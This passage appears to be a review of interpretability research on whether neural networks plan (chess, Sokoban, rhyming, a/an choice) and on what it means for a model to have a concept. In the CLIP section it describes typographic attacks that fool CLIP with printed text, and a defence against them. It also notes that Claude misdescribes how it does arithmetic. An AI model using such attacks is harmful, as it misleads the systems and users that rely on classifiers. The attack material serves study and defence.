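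Neither explanation settles whether a model plans. In the artificial task, the model prepares for future questions but has no influence over what they will be, so pre-caching can occur without planning. A model could also plan after myopic training. People often choose their words to lead up to a particular ending, so a model that represents the likely ending will be better at predicting the next word. This would count as breadcrumbs in the experiment, even though the represented ending would be shaping the words before it.

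### Look-ahead in a chess network

In a game, researchers can work out the best line of play and then look for it inside the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally uses a separate search program to explore continuations, but the researchers switched this off and studied only the network, which scores every legal move in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens, so each square has its own residual stream.

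The researchers wanted positions that simple pattern recognition would be unlikely to solve. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, the network should represent something about h4 before White has moved.

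For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

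They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the one attention weight between those squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. When the researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's destination square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe identified the third move's square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for one trained on a randomly initialised network.

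The patching and the blocked attention weights are better evidence than the probe, because they show that information about a later move affects the choice of the move that leads to it. This goes beyond minimal look-ahead and fits the looser definition of planning. Jenner and colleagues call it look-ahead and don't claim search, since they examined one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Leela receives each new position as a separate input, so it doesn't carry a plan from one move to the next.

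The puzzles were also unusual. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent. A later paper, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), argues that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess network, so a network that looks ahead may not play the move its look-ahead supports.

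### Changing a plan in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues used their stricter definition to test whether an agent plans in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. Unlike a standard transformer, it is recurrent and performs three rounds of internal computation before each move.

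The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it and whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the board itself. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first showed an obvious route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

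Next, the researchers tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the probe's direction for moving along it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size.

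| What the researchers redirected | Layer | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the represented routes guide the agent's behaviour. The researchers changed the route inside the system and the agent followed the new one, which is close to the experiment missing for hippocampal sequences. However, they repeated the "never" signal at every step, so it could have worked as a continuing barrier on the short route. But in the examples they show, the agent's internal route also changed on squares where they hadn't intervened, which a simple barrier wouldn't explain so well.

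The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of it revising its routes. Bush and colleagues think the process resembles a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They also found that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time around the point in training when the probes could read its routes well.

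### How far ahead language models look

These game-playing networks show that training can produce planning of some kind without anyone programming it in. They don't show that language models plan, since chess and Sokoban reward looking ahead much more than most text does. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared tasks directly by training small language models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a network of points. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between the code $A$ for the prompt and the code $B$ for the model's state at a later output token:

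$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

This is zero if knowing one code tells you nothing about the other.

The information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens in the grammar task but stayed high in the path task. For short paths, the prompt code carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

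Each path problem also had two correct answers and one decoy path. For the shorter paths, a model with standard training had 7.6 times as much information about the correct answer it didn't give as about the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness. We would expect it if the model compared the two correct paths, but also if it had only worked out which points connect to the goal. They don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they didn't intervene on the codes. Nearby words in a grammar also carry information about one another, so some of the shared information could appear without the model looking ahead.

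*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that requires several steps of reasoning. Several branches of equal length lead away from a central point, and the model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the connections between the centre and the target within a single forward pass. The only feedback it gets in training is whether its final answer was right.

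A small transformer trained from scratch learned to do this for branches up to three steps long. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, reached seven with a few examples in its prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so seven is a lower bound, and newer models may do better.

The main difficulty seems to be discovering the method. Models trained on problems with six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet the best of those trained on five steps could handle up to eight. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. In an earlier study that mixed short and long problems in training, even small transformers learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the steps, working back from the target, and the models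 solved problems with twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

The attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it also traced the path backwards, at least when there were three or more branches. This is planning by the looser definition because the goal determines the first step, though the model doesn't have to compare how good different routes are. A model that chooses its next word to suit a single later word may need only one or two backward steps, well within the limits that Xu and colleagues found.

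## Whether language models choose a rhyme before writing the line

To write a rhyming couplet, a language model has to end the second line with a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could write most of the line without regard to the rhyme and find a suitable word when it gets to the end, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could choose the last word first and write the line to lead up to it, which would be planning. Either method can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

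### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the influences on "rabbit" with an attribution graph, and many led back to the newline token between the two lines. Features at the word "it" had activated features for rhyming sounds, and these had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the sound and the meaning combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit".

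A simple association between carrots and rabbits wouldn't explain "habit", or why the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active only at the newline, not at "carrot".

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. The original line leads up to "rabbit" with a comparison, "like a starving", but with "rabbit" suppressed, the model dropped the comparison and wrote about "a powerful habit". In the attribution graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons. So the representation of the future word helped to produce that word and also influenced the words before it.

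In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line leads naturally to "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

Finally, they returned to the carrot poem and suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting "green", at one position at a time. This had an effect only at the newline, so the newline is a planning site in this poem, a place where a representation of a future word drives what the model writes.

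It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, their feature dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. The 70 per cent figure can't settle this, because injecting a planned word shows what the model does with it, not whether the model would have planned one by itself. Suppressing "rabbit" gives better evidence on that point, because it removed something the model had produced without intervention.

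### Writing "an" before "accountant"

English speakers have to choose between "a" and "an" before they say the word that decides it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used this fact to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

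They set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that make the future word fit. Suppose a model represents "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and removing this representation stops it from saying "Austin". This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" next whether or not it knew the capital.

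All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest wrote "a" every time. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. A similar task with "is" and "are" showed that smaller models could compute that one dog was left without using that answer to choose the verb, and so still write "there are 1 dog".

In the largest model, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", before the article. When a model had correctly chosen "an", Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero, and its performance fell. When a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and it chose "an" much more often. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models seem to choose by default. Multiplying the features also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models had part of the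 mechanism even though they often failed the task.

The "accountant" features could have raised the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, the researchers repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which left only the direct effect. The interventions then had much less effect, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore seems to pass through intermediate features that promote the right article.

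A sceptic could also object that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, and so not need to plan its ending. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also prepare for the number in "there is 1 dog left", which is not a stock phrase. That is a good answer, although in both tasks the model prepares only for the word after next.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on questions that suggest one noun, such as "eye", and questions that suggest another, such as "heart". Adding this difference to the activations near the end of a question moved the answer towards the other noun. In all 23 models, it also moved the choice between "a" and "an" towards the article that fits the other noun.

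This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that the smallest Qwen-3 models always write "a", because a model could easily pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail the other one. Maar and colleagues counted shifts in frequency rather than correct choices, chose questions that small models could answer, and put one example of each article in the prompt.

The researchers also tested Gemma3 27B, a Google model, on a question in which 4 of 7 keys are lost. The model has to continue "Now there", and normally writes "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. The steering must have affected the number as well as the verb, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers simply wrote "is" into the prompt instead. This was one of the clearest cases, and across the test questions steering changed the number at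 most 9 per cent of the time.

### Writing towards a rhyme

Rhyming a couplet requires a model to look further ahead than choosing an article does. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60 per cent of them with a proper rhyme. In the larger models, they found little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Towards the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line end became active, and attention heads then retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line.

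The researchers next suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

The test for backward planning compared the line a model wrote under steering with the line it wrote normally. The last word was removed from each line, and the model, still steered, filled it in. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce that rhyme from the steered line than from the normal one. It was about equally likely to produce it from either, so the earlier words seem to have done little to prepare for the rhyme.

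There were some exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, features for a particular word, such as "night", became active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase. The results depended on the steering strength, and most couplets had no such features.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion, and the models they tested included some from the same Qwen-3 family. They used ten groups of rhyming words, such as words ending in "-ight", and calculated the average difference in activations between first lines from one group and first lines from another. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token. When that token was the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme nearly as often as they normally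 produced the correct one.

The words before the rhyme changed as well. After a first line about freedom and "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether such changes lead up to the rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left. With the first line gone, only the wording of the second line could suggest the rhyme. Every model produced words with the right sound more often than chance. The rate was about the same for steered lines as for normal ones.

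The two tests differ in which text is available to the model. Hanna and Ameisen steered at the end of the first line, so that line was still present when the model filled in the last word. The model could get the new rhyme from there, leaving little for the second line to add. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test can detect a much weaker influence from the second line. Both results could be right if the second line carries some trace of the coming rhyme but the model hardly relies on it.

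The trace might also come from the subject matter. Many "-ight" words are about light and darkness, so an average over lines that end in them may carry that theme along with the sound. A steered line could then mention golden light because of the theme, and "light" would reappear later without the model having planned any rhyme. Maar and colleagues replaced training lines when a group used the same word too often, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. A better test would steer between words that differ in sound but not much in meaning, such as "grief" and "pain", and then delete the first line as before.

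### Planning in computer code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a test that would work on any text. It has three main steps:

1. Find the features that explain the model's choice of its next token.
2. Keep the features that point towards a token the model will write later.
3. Suppress those features and let the model continue. It is planning if the next token changes, at least one token between the two changes, and the later token disappears.

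If suppressing a feature has an effect only immediately before the later token, the model is improvising. The researchers draw no conclusion when suppression produces nonsense or when the later token already appears in the prompt.

They tried the test on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model than Gemma3 27B, with the same line about the carrot. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed the test. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word, where features for the sound combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

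On programming problems, the same model seemed to do both. One problem was to sort pairs of school subjects and marks by the mark, the second item in each pair. Python counts from 0, so the correct program contains a "1" to pick out that item. A feature pointing to this "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma and continue. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, without specifying how to sort the list.

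Of 60 problems that the model could solve, the test was conclusive for 24, showing planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. On one problem, this version had features for both the correct "2" and a mistaken minus sign. Suppressing the features for the minus sign led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction training improves a model's choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan.

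The test is easier to pass than Hanna and Ameisen's because the tokens in between only have to change, not suit the later token. Suppressing any feature that matters to a program could make the model write something different, in which the later token never appears. Suppressing other features equally strongly would show how often this happens. The minus sign case is more convincing, since general damage would rarely turn a wrong formula into the right one.

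### The rhyme at the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planning site was the newline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same planning site in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used probes to predict the final word of the second line from activations at the newline. In the largest model of each family, these probes worked much better than probes trained on the position just after the newline. But on ordinary text, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

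Still, a probe's success is weak evidence here that the model has chosen a rhyme, because the first line already ends with the rhyme sound. If the newline picks up information from the word before it, a probe can use that sound to predict the next rhyme, even if the model never uses the copied information. Ma and Rui raise this possibility themselves.

They therefore patched activations between poems. In one pair of prompts, a character feels a sudden sense of "fright" in the first and "fear" in the second. They patched the activations at one position from the second prompt into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often this worked when they patched every layer at that position.

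| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the newline. The other models also had rhyme information there, in some cases very clearly, but took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

The effect of patching a single layer in Gemma-3-27B depended on the layer's depth. In early layers, patching the last word redirected the rhyme and patching the newline did nothing. Around layer 30 of 62 this reversed, and at layer 33 patching the newline redirected 63 per cent of the lines. The interval is wide, 48 to 78 per cent, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Patching the last word stops working at about the layer where patching the newline starts to work, which is good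 evidence that the model normally copies the rhyme to the newline and reads it from there afterwards.

Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads. When they replaced only what these heads carried from the last word to the newline, 57 per cent of lines took the new rhyme. This was about nine-tenths of the effect of the best single-layer patch. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

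Even this model doesn't need the newline, though. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to it, the model still rhymed and planned well. It could also do both when they blocked only the last word of the first line, but blocking the word and the newline together did serious damage. The model seems to store the rhyme in both places and can use either.

The result differs again in small models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, originally reported finding the same planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as in Claude. ("Prolepsis" here means that a model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it.) In one prompt, the third line ends with "about" and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" words and injected one for "around". Doing this at the last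 position of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.46, while doing it at any other position had no effect.

But the last position of this prompt comes immediately before the missing word, whereas Claude's newline comes before the whole line. Changing the next word at that point is just as possible if the model improvises. In a correction added in July 2026, Jacopin acknowledges the difference and reports that the newline has no effect in these two models.

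The first version also concluded that planning cannot be detected without cross-layer features of the kind Anthropic uses, because six other methods had failed to redirect the rhyme. The correction limits this conclusion to the methods tested. Maar and colleagues did redirect rhymes with a simple steering vector, but they added it at the end of the previous line.

A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested the newline more thoroughly in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin injected a word's features at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word came out as the first word of the line, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. Claude had instead put the injected word at the end of the line.

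Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, so the experiment could have missed a plan stored in some other way. To avoid this problem, Jacopin next replaced all the activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the result found in Claude applies rather than a refutation of it. That is reasonable, because the small models may take the rhyme from the last word of the previous line, as most of Ma and Rui's models do.

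### Does steering at the rhyme word count?

The papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Steering or patching the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme in most of the open models, though it works poorly in some of the smallest. Doing the same at the newline works in far fewer. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect there in Gemma2 9B as well as Gemma3 27B, but this doesn't contradict Ma and Rui, who didn't test the Gemma2 models.

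The main factual disagreement is whether open models write towards the rhyme. Maar and colleagues find some evidence of this in every model they tested, while Hanna and Ameisen find little in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The remaining differences come mostly from what each paper counts as planning or a planning site.

| | Requirement for the future word or rhyme | Requirement for the words before it |
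|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | An internal representation causes it | The same representation causes words that make it fit |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering an earlier position changes it | They make it more likely |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature that points to it removes it | The next word and at least one other change |
| Ma and Rui | Patching an earlier position redirects it | None |
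| Jacopin | The newline affects it, and features for it are active there | None |

A model that only improvises would write most of the second line, then use the sound stored at the word "it" to pick a rhyme. If a researcher changed that sound, the model would end the line differently, just as it would if the first line were rewritten to end in "rain". So a change in the rhyme after steering at the rhyme word fits improvisation as well as planning, and shouldn't by itself count as evidence of a plan.

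Ma and Rui use the term "planning site" inconsistently. They define it as any position where a patch changes the rhyme, which would include the last word of the first line. Yet they describe models that depend on that word as merely conditioning on it, and they reserve the term for the newline. The second usage is better because the last word already has a sound, whereas the model has to add any rhyme information found at the newline.

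At the newline, a model might store only a sound and choose the word later. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, a forum post, distinguishes how far ahead a model plans from how specific its plan is. Claude's features were for particular words, whereas Ma and Rui's patches changed only which sound the line ended on. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models between "light" and "night", which rhyme. This changed the probability of either word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B, so the larger model may have something closer to a plan for a particular word.

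A model is planning rather than improvising, then, if the words before the rhyme set up the rhyme. Steering at the rhyme word can help test for this if the researchers also examine those earlier words. Maar and colleagues examined them when they deleted the first line, so their results support more than forward planning, subject to the doubt about themes.

### Which models plan, and in what sense

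Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in at least some poems, by the looser definition of planning that doesn't require comparing options. "Rabbit" and "habit" are also active together, which suggests that the model considers more than one ending. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that it works out what line each word would require and chooses between them, so the result doesn't establish that the model uses search.

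The largest Qwen-3 model that Hanna and Ameisen studied plans in the same sense when it writes "an accountant", but only over a very short distance. In couplets, it mostly retrieves the rhyme when needed. Among open models, Gemma3 27B is the best example of planning across a line. It stores the coming rhyme at the newline, later uses what it stored there, and writes words that make the rhyme more likely. Some of the evidence about these word choices could still be explained by the couplet's theme.

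For models with around 2 billion parameters or fewer, improvisation explains most of the rhyming results better than planning does. The results on programming problems suggest that such a model may still plan in other tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning became stronger with model size, as did Maar and colleagues, so small models' failures to plan are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

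None of these conclusions needed a comparison with brains. Maar and colleagues mention that people plan ahead when they speak and suggest that language models might do something similar. The comparison gives them a hypothesis, but their measurements would mean the same without it. Lindsey and colleagues had expected improvisation, but they found planning when they traced the influences on a single word.

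An argument from the brain would have started from weaker evidence than we have from Claude, because nobody has yet redirected a rat's hippocampal sequence the way Lindsey and colleagues redirected Claude's line.

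## What it takes to have a concept

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features in the carrot poem, they relied on a label they had chosen to describe the text that activates those features. Saying that Claude has the concept of a rabbit goes further than the label does. People have drawn similar conclusions about brains, most famously from neurons that respond to a single celebrity.

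### Halle Berry and Spider-Man

In a 2005 study, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues showed pictures to people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus. The electrodes recorded which neurons fired. One neuron responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, even in costume, to sketches of her, and to her written name, but not to other names. Quiroga later called such neurons "concept cells".

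*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI system that pairs a network for images with a network for text. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. The researchers studied the image network, so they tested words by showing it pictures of them. One neuron responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of him, and the word "spider". In an older image network, a neuron that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

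Both studies measured what makes a neuron active. Quiroga's team could show each patient only a limited number of pictures, so the Halle Berry neuron might also respond to things they didn't show. In a 2008 paper, the team argued against "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to only one person or thing.

Goh and colleagues could test far more images, and they hand-labelled about 650 that activated a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent of the images were related to Trump. But the neuron also responded, though more weakly, to people who had worked with Trump, such as Mike Pence. The researchers describe such a neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

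The Spider-Man neuron also responds to actual spiders, although anyone who has the concept of Spider-Man knows he is not a spider. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* therefore warns that the name "concept neurons" might lead people to overinterpret these units, and compares them to topics instead. OpenAI's announcement of the research more boldly suggested that abstraction may be a mechanism shared by natural and artificial vision. That hypothesis is reasonable, but two neurons can come to respond to similar things by different steps.

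### Four meanings and four tests

"The model has the concept of an apple" can mean at least four things, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Something in the model responds to apples | Present apples, and also pears and apple pie, and measure the response |
| The same thing responds across forms and languages | Compare photographs, drawings, the word "apple" and the French word "pomme" |
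| The model uses it in inference | Replace it with the representation of a cherry and ask what kind of tree the fruit grows on |
| The model can combine it freely with other concepts | Repeat the swap in many unrelated sentences, including combinations absent from training |

The first meaning is very weak, since a smoke alarm meets it by responding to smoke. The fourth comes from the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, anyone who can think that John is happy, and who knows what it is to be sad, must also be able to think that John is sad. In general, a thinker who can think that $a$ is $F$ must be able to think that $a$ is $G$ for every property $G$ they grasp.

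Testing whether a model can combine concepts in new ways is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly. With 50 states and 20 properties, there are 1,000 possible thoughts of the form "this state has that property". A model could have memorised many of them from its training text, so success on familiar combinations doesn't show that it can form new ones.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

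In one demonstration, researchers stuck a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP then classified the photograph as an iPod.

Goh and colleagues also tested such "typographic attacks" on 1,000 photographs by printing text eight times over each one. The word "trash" made CLIP choose "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time, although it changed less than 8 per cent of the pixels. Dollar signs made it choose "piggy bank" 36.4 per cent of the time. They found both attacks by looking for neurons that respond to an object and to related text.

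These results support the second meaning, because they show CLIP treating a thing and its name as evidence for the same category. They also show that this meaning requires little, since CLIP meets it yet confuses an apple labelled "iPod" with the device. A person who can recognise an iPod and read the word doesn't make that mistake.

However, the mistake is weak evidence that CLIP fails to represent the apple. CLIP picks the caption that best fits an image, and a picture containing the word "iPod" does fit the caption "iPod" in one sense. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues found in *Dyslexify* that particular attention heads in the later layers of CLIP image networks extract written text and pass it on. They used this finding to defend the networks against typographic attacks. The network may therefore represent both the fruit and the writing, but give too much weight to the writing when it picks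 a caption.

Experiments also suggest that CLIP's neurons affect its output. Goh and colleagues gave the image network a blank picture, artificially activated neurons associated with particular emotions, and found that the scores for the matching emotion words rose. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traced each neuron's influence through later attention heads and found that each had a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that, in a system that adds vision to a language model trained only on text, changing such neurons can remove a concept from the system's caption.

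CLIP can combine concepts in a limited way too. It has fewer emotion neurons than English has emotion words, so it represents the other emotions as sums of neurons. "Bored" is roughly "relaxed" plus "grumpy", and "surprised" is "celebration" plus "shock". But a sum is the same in any order. If a model represented "the dog chased the cat" only by adding up the three concepts, it couldn't distinguish this from "the cat chased the dog". Evans's constraint requires keeping track of which concept plays which role.

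### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness, and other features selected the language of the answer. The groups they identified as multilingual contained 27 features. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified attribution graphs, so the shared features did not all matter equally in every language.

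The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- They replaced the features that identify the language, and the model answered in the new language.

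The replacement features for synonyms and for "hot" came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese. This is much better evidence for the second meaning than finding that a feature is active in three languages, because it shows that later layers use the feature the same way in all three. One weakness is that the synonym features needed about four times their normal strength to change the answer, and the researchers used six times.

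The experiments are also relevant to the fourth meaning. Two operations, two adjectives and three languages give $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$ combinations. The original prompts cover three of these, and replacing either the operation or the adjective adds six more. The remaining three, a synonym for "hot" in each language, would require replacing both at once. Covering nine of the twelve combinations is encouraging, but all twelve are common in ordinary text.

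To see whether sharing is widespread, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and compared the features active in each paragraph with those active in its translation. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of active features, their overlap is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The researchers used unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as a baseline. Translations shared many more features in the middle layers than at the beginning or end of the model, as we would expect if the model converts words into something more abstract and then back into words. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does.

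Claude's concept of largeness is shared across languages, but it is not entirely neutral between them. Features for largeness often promote English words directly, while words in other languages depend more on additional, language-specific features.

### From Dallas to Austin

A model could name the capital of the state containing Dallas in one step if it had learned that "Dallas" and "capital" usually go with "Austin". The attribution graph suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses both a shortcut like this and a two-step route. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

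Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so this is a good test of inference. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The model therefore represents the state separately from the question about it.

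Swapping Texas for California made the model answer "Sacramento", as the two-step account predicts. This supports the third meaning, that Claude uses its representation of a state to reach a conclusion about that state. As with any such swap, a second question about the state would strengthen the evidence.

The experiment provides less support for free combination. The researchers also swapped in places that are not US states, and some of these needed a stronger push to change the answer. They suggest that the features for those places may fit less naturally into the mechanism this prompt activates. People move easily from the capital of Texas to the capital of China, though they might also need a moment to adjust if the question had been about states.

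Some of the best evidence for combination comes from arithmetic. Claude has a feature that is active when it adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model has to predict a number that depends on such a sum. For example, the correct year for a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

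This test is demanding because nothing in the citation mentions addition and the researchers could work out the wrong answer in advance. It shows that one representation has the same function in very different contexts. But the feature covers only one entry in an addition table, which is much less than the concept of addition.

A model may also be unable to describe how it uses a representation. Claude adds 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit in parallel. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Asking a model to explain a concept is therefore a poor substitute for any of the four tests.

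### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers usually extract a dictionary of features with a second network called a sparse autoencoder. In 2025, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that looked about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. They judged interpretability with an automated procedure in which a language model describes a feature from examples, then uses its description to predict where else the feature will be active.

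A transformer with random weights still preserves information about its input. If the word "rabbit" always produces a recognisable pattern of activations, a learned dictionary can pick it out as a feature that is easy to describe. So finding a feature with a clear label is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept, even in the first of the four senses.

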